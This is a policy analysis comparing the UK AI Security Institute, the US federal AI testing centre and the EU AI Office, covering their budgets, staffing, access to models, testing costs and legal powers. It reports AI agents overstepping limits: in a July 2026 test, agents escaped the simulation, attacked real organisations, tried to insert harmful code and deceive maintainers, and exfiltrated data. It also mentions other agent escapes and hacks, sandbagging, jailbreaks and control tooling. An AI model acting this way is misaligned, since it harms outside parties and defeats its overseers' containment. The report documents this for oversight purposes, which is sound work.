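The UK government opened what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public laboratory for AI, eleven years after it closed its forensic laboratory, the Forensic Science Service (FSS). Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make effective policy on it. AISI's scientists work inside a ministry, so ministers can get the kind of in-house advice that the Home Office lost when the FSS closed. But developers still supply the models that AISI tests, run most of them on their own servers, and compete with AISI for staff.

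### Staff and money

By early 2024 AISI had about two dozen researchers with more than 165 years of combined experience, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. That is about seven years each, compared with 17 for the London toxicologists who left forensic science when the FSS closed. Seven years counts for more in AI, though, because most of the methods AISI uses are newer than that. By then the institute had also brought in 22 partner organisations to share the work.

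Several of AISI's leaders came from AI developers. According to AISI's *About* page, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

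AISI can afford 100 technical employees on its budget of £66 million a year. At IFP's American estimate of $350,000 each, they would cost $35 million, less than half of that budget. The most senior researchers are harder to hire, because developers can pay them far more than a civil service salary. But AISI can offer them the chance to study unreleased models from several rival companies, which no developer can.

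It is much harder to tell how many people leave. AISI's page names the companies its leaders came from, but doesn't say how many staff have left to work for one. MPs had the same difficulty with the FSS's scientists. Publishing a yearly count of departures, including how many people joined developers, would cost almost nothing and give early warning if the institute were losing its expertise. Its leadership has already changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been there only a few months in December 2025, and by November 2026 the institute had two new directors.

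Movement between government and developers can also create conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA is separate from AISI, but both work in a field where few people have the necessary skills, and many of those people have worked for a developer or may want to. AISI could hardly have tested models so soon without hiring such people.

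In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify the period over which the money will be spent. It would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

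AISI has survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and the Labour Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, praised Sunak for doing so and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could shrink or close it without new legislation.

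### What AISI has produced

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Some of this work led directly to repairs. Tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. AISI also ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, and tried out methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

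AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which it released in April 2024. Inspect handles the prompts, gives the model tools, and can use a second model to grade the answers. AISI later added software for isolating agents from other computers and a library called ControlArena for experiments on keeping AI agents under control. In 2026 it released parts of the research software behind its own tests, along with Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did. Governments, companies and universities around the world use these tools.

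Open tools such as Inspect save other institutes from building the same software. The police in England and Wales duplicated this kind of work, with 59 organisations separately proving that their forensic methods worked. Open tools would also remain available if AISI closed, whereas much of the FSS's expertise left with its scientists. But Inspect only provides the software for running tests. AISI keeps many of its cyber tasks private, so another government would have to write its own or ask to use them.

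AISI's published findings have become more pointed. An earlier article, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of particular models. In 2026 AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI needs OpenAI's permission to test the company's next model, so it had a reason to withhold this finding. Publishing it is good evidence of independence, though it doesn't show what AISI may have left out of other reports.

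### Voluntary access or a legal right

AISI gets models from the leading developers under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News noted in its coverage of the July incident. The government has signed wider agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all including commitments to work with AISI. A research partnership with Google DeepMind allows the two to share data and publish together, and Microsoft signed up in May 2026. Beaumont thought developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous and reproducible. Developers also get free help from skilled people in finding faults that could embarrass them later.

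Supporters of the voluntary system can point out that it gives AISI more than a law easily could. AISI says it has privileged access to how companies develop their models and that it supports their decisions about safety. In 2026 its staff also tested the systems companies use internally to monitor their own AI. A law could require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it could hardly require engineers to be candid about their doubts. A statutory definition of which models to test might also be out of date within a year.

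Critics argue that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, because a developer loses little by sharing a model it expects to pass but has much more to lose if a test might delay a profitable launch. A company that waits for the results may also fall behind a rival that refuses testing. The American campaign group ARI and other organisations told the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The argument applies equally to Britain. In September Onwurah asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

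Forensic science offers some evidence that legal powers would not end cooperation. Laboratories still report their own mistakes to the Forensic Science Regulator every week, although the regulator has been able to act against them since 2022. The comparison is imperfect because a forensic laboratory in England can't easily move its work abroad.

Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle. Most of the leading developers are American, and in September the White House asked them to withhold new models from AISI for a time. If British law had required access, the companies would have had to disobey one government, and most would probably have disobeyed Britain. Parliament could ban them from selling untested models in the UK, but that would also hurt British businesses and public services. A legal right of access would be more useful against a company that simply preferred not to cooperate, and it would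 clearly oblige Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to provide access.

If every developer refused to cooperate, AISI could still test open-weight models (those that developers publish for download) without permission. In July it reported that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI could therefore use open-weight models to estimate what the best closed models could do about half a year earlier. That would be useful for planning defences, but too late for a minister worried about next week's release.

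The government has so far chosen to ask developers to cooperate. In November Burnham asked them to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham also told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked about this, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

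The best arrangement is probably to give AISI a narrow legal right to test models before release and leave everything else to voluntary agreements. AISI could use the right if the agreements failed, and would rarely need to enforce it otherwise.

### What it costs to test a model properly

Once AISI has a model, it has to decide how much computing power to use in testing it. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI with the AI security company Irregular, compared models released before November 2025 with newer ones. AISI let each agent use up to 50 million tokens on a task, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed. Older models gained less from the higher limits.

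A later, larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, tested up to 12 models at increasing token limits on seven sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. According to AISI, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved performance on a set of difficult academic questions by about 22%.

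Low token limits also make progress look slower than it is. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens. A government that relied on tests with the lower limit would therefore underestimate how soon models will be able to complete longer cyber tasks.

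In the March study, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, 25 times as many. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

With the limit at 50 million tokens, AISI paid only about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. But it has to test a model on many tasks, with several attempts at each. It also found that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. The table shows the cost of testing one model on 78 tasks, ten times each. The first row uses AISI's average cost per attempt, and the other two assume that costs rise in proportion to the token limit.

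| Token limit per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost for one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | $10 | $7,800 |
| 1 billion | $200 | $156,000 |
| 5 billion | $1,000 | $780,000 |

AISI tested roughly 15 models a year in its first two years. Giving each one the most expensive test in the table would cost nearly $12 million a year, more than a tenth of AISI's original budget, for cyber tasks alone. AISI could afford this, especially with the new money. A small institute in another country might not be able to, and would then have to rely on AISI's results or the developer's. Falling token prices would lower the cost, but better models also require harder and longer tests.

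These bills also affect AISI's independence, because the money goes to the companies it is testing. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, but it usually can't run closed models there, so it must either pay the company for use of the model or accept free use. Paying full price makes scrutiny expensive, and accepting free tokens lets the company decide how many AISI gets. In both cases AISI would be wise to agree the amount before the test starts, when nobody knows whether the results will be awkward.

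The institute is trying to reduce the resources its tests need. It has released optstop, a tool that stops a set of tests once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues testing where there is still doubt. It is also working on ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones and to find the smallest budget that gives a meaningful answer. It now tests frontier models at several budgets, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

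### Credits for a biosecurity laboratory

The government has accepted much larger contributions from developers for another public project. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, plus access to models and dedicated technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its own models.

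Up to two thirds of the announced £300 million will therefore come from two developers as credits, which Stan (2026) stresses, in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, are not cash. A credit is worth less to the laboratory than money because it can be spent only on the issuing company's products. It may also cost the company much less than its stated value, since the company sets the price and may have spare computing power. The announcement doesn't explain when the credits expire, how the companies will price them, or whether a company can withdraw them.

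The laboratory will be an independent non-profit, and evaluating OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is not its main job, so its conflict of interest is smaller than AISI's would be under the same deal. But the laboratory will also study biological risks that advances in AI make possible. If it found that one of its sponsors' models made a dangerous task much easier, it would have to publish a finding that could damage a company it relied on every day.

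The public money gives the laboratory some protection, because it could keep paying its scientists if the credits stopped. It would still have to rebuild any work designed around a particular company's model. Having two rival sponsors makes this easier, provided the laboratory can move its work from one to the other. It would also help to fix the credits for a set number of years, whatever the laboratory publishes, so that neither company can use a renewal to influence its findings.

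### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI made a serious mistake of its own. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents based on seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation's intended limits and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

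The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its security staff spotted unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI says that in several cases only a person's alertness stopped the agent from succeeding.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters, but it also made mistakes in some of the instructions, which led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents were also not explicitly told what they must not do online. AISI admitted it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

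AISI had the knowledge to prevent this but did not apply it to a routine cyber test. Three months earlier, an agent it had put in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it, despite measures meant to prevent this. AISI had also built a benchmark for measuring whether agents can escape such environments, and it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Forensic laboratories prevent this kind of lapse with checklists and quality managers, which are dull and expensive but don't depend on the right researcher thinking of the problem in time.

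AISI responded better than many organisations would have. It published an account of the incident, including its own errors, and contacted people who had been affected. It promised to monitor tests as they run, justify internet access each time, check that tasks can be solved as intended, and search its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. In October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did (AISI, 2026).

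AISI was a little generous to itself in its account, though. It called the agents' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", but the evaluation was not testing for it, and general security monitoring found it. The public learned of the problem because AISI reported itself, as Randox and Synlab had. A forensic laboratory that makes such a mistake faces a regulator with legal powers and may lose its accreditation. AISI has no equivalent regulator. METR's review is a useful substitute, but AISI chose METR and was negotiating the review's scope with it.

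The incident also reduced Britain's ability to test AI, because AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, most of them for about nine weeks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would have grown by more than a third in that time. No other public laboratory in Britain could take over the work. The state would have the same problem if AISI lost its access to models or much of its staff.

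### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's directors sent Burnham a warning, and he read parts of it to MPs the next day. In those passages of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work for more powerful systems.

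Burnham had a technical judgement from public employees with no model to sell, and could publish it within a day. A government hopes to get this from in-house capacity. Developers had given similar warnings, but a minister who heard them only from developers would have had to wonder about the developers' motives.

The letter also concerns companies' use of AI to build their next models. AISI is poorly placed to see this work because it happens inside the companies, months before there is a finished model to test. AISI can measure how well a released model does research tasks, but only the company knows how much faster its own research is going. In the days before the hearing, Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research. Experts placed inside the companies, as Burnham suggested, could check the answers, but AISI has no right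 to send them without the companies' consent.

If the directors are right about the pace, AISI's tests will also go out of date sooner, leaving it less time to replace them. The government is also giving it more to do. AISI has to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries as well as to developers. The extra £120 million will pay for more people, but the staff who can write a standard or advise a foreign government often also design the tests.

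## The US centre for testing AI models

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government can put far more pressure on them than Britain can. But the US public testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much weaker than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It has about an eighth of AISI's budget and no permanent director. CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

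### Three names and a changing mandate

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed it towards national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed again after Trump ordered officials in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*).

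The centre kept testing AI models through these changes. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's AI, and in 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, although many had expected it to switch from AI safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, and they build on older agreements that the centre had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

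The centre's mandate now combines testing AI models with promoting American AI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre also compares American models with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign ones. It is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented five priorities for the centre, most of which concerned the spread of American AI and competition with China.

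These aims can conflict. If the centre reported that an American model could help someone build a weapon, a foreign government might cite the report to justify regulation that the centre is meant to resist. A critical report on a Chinese model does not create this problem. This may be why the centre's public evaluations have concentrated on Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But those models are also open-weight, so the centre can test them without anyone's permission and has no developer's secrets to protect.

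### Directors and reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left the director's job after four days, reportedly not by choice. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that other staff had also left, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST was its acting director.

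The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the change dates from June, when unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that officials had ordered a pause in public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) gives national security as the official reason.

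The centre still publishes some of its work. It has released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the reported pause. In October it published guidance with two security agencies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. Two of them, securing the monitoring systems themselves and checking containment before restarting an agent, would have been useful to AISI in July. In November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do a task. The missing publications are mainly reports on American models, which are the ones that American developers might find embarrassing.

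A government can protect the dangerous details without hiding its conclusions. AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 while keeping many of its cyber tasks private. There are reasonable arguments for secrecy, because criminals can learn from a detailed report which model is best at hacking, and a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them.

Ted Budd, a senator from the president's Republican Party, objected to the pause within weeks. In a letter to two White House officials on 26 June, he raised the reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing. He wanted it to publish where possible, arguing that good research by its experts helps the American companies that build models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Others in Congress took up the question in August.

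### Closer to the White House

Two former government officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had described a more formal plan. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the plan was to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months before, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

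A White House official told The Information that the administration made the change because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Some supporters told the AP that the change could also bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The history of forensic science gives some weight to the argument for being closer to decision-makers. Technical advice is of little use if they don't ask for it, and the Home Office closed the Forensic Science Service (FSS) without consulting its own chief scientific adviser.

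Critics fear that officials close to the president will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told the AP that she hoped to see nonpartisan experts in such institutions. Nobody has publicly documented a case of the White House changing a result, but an outsider could hardly discover one when there are no reports on American models. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of advisers.

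The move and the lack of publication would each be easier to defend alone. An agency can publish nothing and still be independent of the people it advises, while a published report can be used to hold scientists to account even if they brief the president in private. AISI's directors also work for a government, but the British Prime Minister made parts of their November warning public within a day.

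### What the centre can afford

IFP put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million: up to $10 million from Congress, plus half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund made for 2025 and 2026. The AP's figure of $10 million a year leaves out the loan. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million, with $11 million as a base and $16 million to test frontier models faster and do more work on foreign ones. It prepared this request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released.

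IFP estimates that a minimal centre would need $26 million a year for basic tests of new American and foreign models, simple standards and a little research on foreign competition. A full centre, able to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, would need $84 million. The extra money would pay for more frequent testing, closer work with intelligence agencies and a system for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks, among other things.

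These estimates come from IFP, an advocacy group that wants Congress to spend more on the centre. It consulted members of evaluation organisations, who are likely to agree. The minimal figure is very close to the administration's request, but IFP knew about the request when it published, so the match is only weak evidence that the figure is right. IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That comparison isn't very informative, because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the government's budget.

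IFP's study starts with a base budget for staff and overheads, then adds 10% of that base for outside contracts and 8% for computing. The total is 118% of the base, so an $84 million budget implies a base of about $71 million. The table applies the same proportions to the other budgets and estimates how many people each would employ, using IFP's cost of about $350,000 per person plus 10% for other overheads.

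| Annual budget | Staff and overheads | Contracts | Computing | Approximate staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 million (2026 funding) | $12.7 million | $1.3 million | $1.0 million | 33 |
| $26 million (minimal) | $22.0 million | $2.2 million | $1.8 million | 57 |
| $84 million (full) | $71.2 million | $7.1 million | $5.7 million | 185 |
| $107 million (full, five times the computing) | $71.2 million | $7.1 million | $28.5 million | 185 |

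Because computing is a small part of the budget, spending five times as much on it raises the total by only 27%. The increase might well be necessary, since models can do much more when testers give them more tokens. At AISI's prices, the most expensive cyber test described earlier, with 5 billion tokens for each attempt, would cost about $780,000 per model. With their original computing budgets, the minimal centre could afford two of these tests a year and the full centre seven, with almost nothing left for biology or other subjects. The full centre's enlarged computing budget would pay for 36. Developers may let the centre use their models free of charge, which would allow more testing on the same budget but leave developers in control of how much testing the centre does.

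Staff are harder to add than computing power. On these figures, the centre's 2026 funding would support about a third as many people as AISI has in technical jobs alone. The AI Action Plan gives the centre many duties besides testing, so presumably even fewer people there test models.

The shortage of money is partly a choice. NIST's six laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Raising the centre's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible money, but other laboratories would lose that amount. NIST also does some AI testing outside the centre. In July 2026 it announced a separate programme that will use its own data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

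Two of IFP's other suggestions have drawbacks familiar from Britain. One is that other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre, though IFP itself considers this only a stopgap. The FSS depended on selling tests to the police, and when they bought less, its income fell faster than its costs. IFP also backs a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships quickly, but if AI developers gave much of the money, they would be helping to fund the body that tests their products.

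### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for testing the most capable models before release. He had cancelled a signing in May, officially out of concern that the order might hold back innovation, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026).

Most of the new system concerns cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials develops classified tests of how well a model can carry them out. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, then decides which models exceed a secret threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to these models for up to 30 days. After that,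 "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can use the models before everyone else to strengthen their defences.

Thirty days would be much longer than the few days AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But thirty days is the maximum, and developers take part voluntarily, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* also notes. It is also unclear how the NSA decides that a model is covered before receiving it. The first decision may have to rely on the developer's own results.

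The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Those partners gain a commercial advantage because they get a better model before their competitors do. The federation proposes that NIST publish criteria and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

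Others doubted that the government had enough people to carry out the order. Critics quoted by Ars Technica called it performative and said that cost-cutting under Trump had gutted federal security teams. The NSA has many skilled hackers, but the number working on AI models is not public. Because the order focuses on cyber, it is also unclear who would test whether models could help make biological weapons or resist human control. CAISI's mandate covers biology, but its budget is small and it no longer publishes its findings on American models.

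The White House finished the detailed framework for these tests in August. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration nevertheless declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

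Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a threshold would help developers keep their models just below it. But the government could publish who does the testing, how long it takes and how a developer can appeal without revealing the test questions. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code is public, and defence lawyers can use it to challenge a laboratory's work. Without a published framework, neither Congress nor a developer's competitors can tell whether the government applies the same rules to every company.

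### Strong powers and few testers

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government showed that it did not have to rely on voluntary cooperation. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. An online service can't easily check its users' nationality, which may explain why Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July.

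Other companies acted on government requests without an order. On 26 June OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the administration's request (AP, 2026). In September, developers also complied with the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI.

The US government can therefore take a model off the market within days, although its public testing centre has funding for perhaps a few dozen people. Britain has more than 100 technical staff at AISI but no legal right to see a model. A government needs only legal authority and a decision to withdraw a model, but it needs skilled testers to work out whether the model is dangerous, which safeguards would reduce the danger, and when it can safely return. Without them, it may ban a model that is no worse than its rivals or allow one that it should have stopped, and it may have to rely on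 the developer to find out which mistake it has made.

The American government as a whole may know more about AI models than its public centre does, since intelligence agencies can test them in secret. The early evidence is mixed, though. Federal agencies had uneven access to Mythos in the weeks after its release, and what one agency learns is of little use to the others if it isn't shared.

Strong powers help a government get access, because a company that fears a ban has good reason to submit its model for testing. But they may also make the company less candid. An engineer worried about an ambiguous result may hesitate to share it with officials who could withdraw the product the same week. A capable testing centre would ease this problem, because it could investigate the result and recommend something less drastic than a ban. This may be one reason OpenAI has asked policymakers to give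 the centre more money and support, though a company may also prefer a federal tester it knows to a stricter regulator.

In September Trump also asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November the administration had not explained how it would check that the developers were complying.

### The bill to put the centre into law

Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre, so a president can rename it, redirect it or let it shrink. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, would establish it in law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

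The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice what Congress provided for 2026, but less than the administration requested for 2027 and less than IFP's minimal budget. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Whatever amount the bill authorises, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

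The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and withdrew that amendment too. The cap could be a more serious limit than the budget, because a government can buy more computing power within weeks of finding the money, but it can't hire more experts than the cap allows without changing the law.

The bill appears to have gone no further than the committee vote, and the full House and the Senate would still have to pass it. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a wider draft law that would establish the centre and override many state AI laws. Nobody on the committee voted against a permanent testing centre, but the centre would be much harder to get through Congress if it were combined with limits on state laws.

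## The EU AI Office and the private firms that evaluate AI

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. It can legally order a developer to let officials examine an AI model, which neither AISI nor the US testing centre can do. But it has a small technical staff and buys much of its testing from outside, as police forces in England and Wales buy forensic science.

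### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All these developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control, its developer must also assess and reduce this "systemic risk". The Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models.

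*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Office's powers escalate. The Office can first demand documents and information, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

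*Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate AI models and appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission can request a model's source code, as well as access to the model through an API (the interface that lets other software use it) or by other technical means. It is unclear from the article whether a developer must switch off the model's filters or supply enough tokens for long tests. Much will depend on the detailed rules the Commission has to adopt.

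Article 92 doesn't provide for routine testing either. The AI Office can evaluate a model only to resolve doubts about compliance that the developer's information leaves open, or to investigate a systemic risk, and it must first consult a board of the member states. It must also give reasons and a deadline with each request for access. These steps protect developers from arbitrary demands but take time. AISI often tests models in the days before release, while the AI Office will probably mostly evaluate models already on sale.

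The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 of the act applies the 3% maximum to them too. With a 1% maximum, a company with something to hide might have found it cheaper to refuse than to comply.

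### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Commission still prefers to start with informal technical discussions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers had received no request because officials had already been talking closely with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

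Virkkunen asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, and how they monitor the use of models after release. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The answers could help a regulator with few testers of its own by showing which risks others have been able to check.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both developers had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If the replies are also insufficient,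 the AI Office will have grounds for an evaluation.

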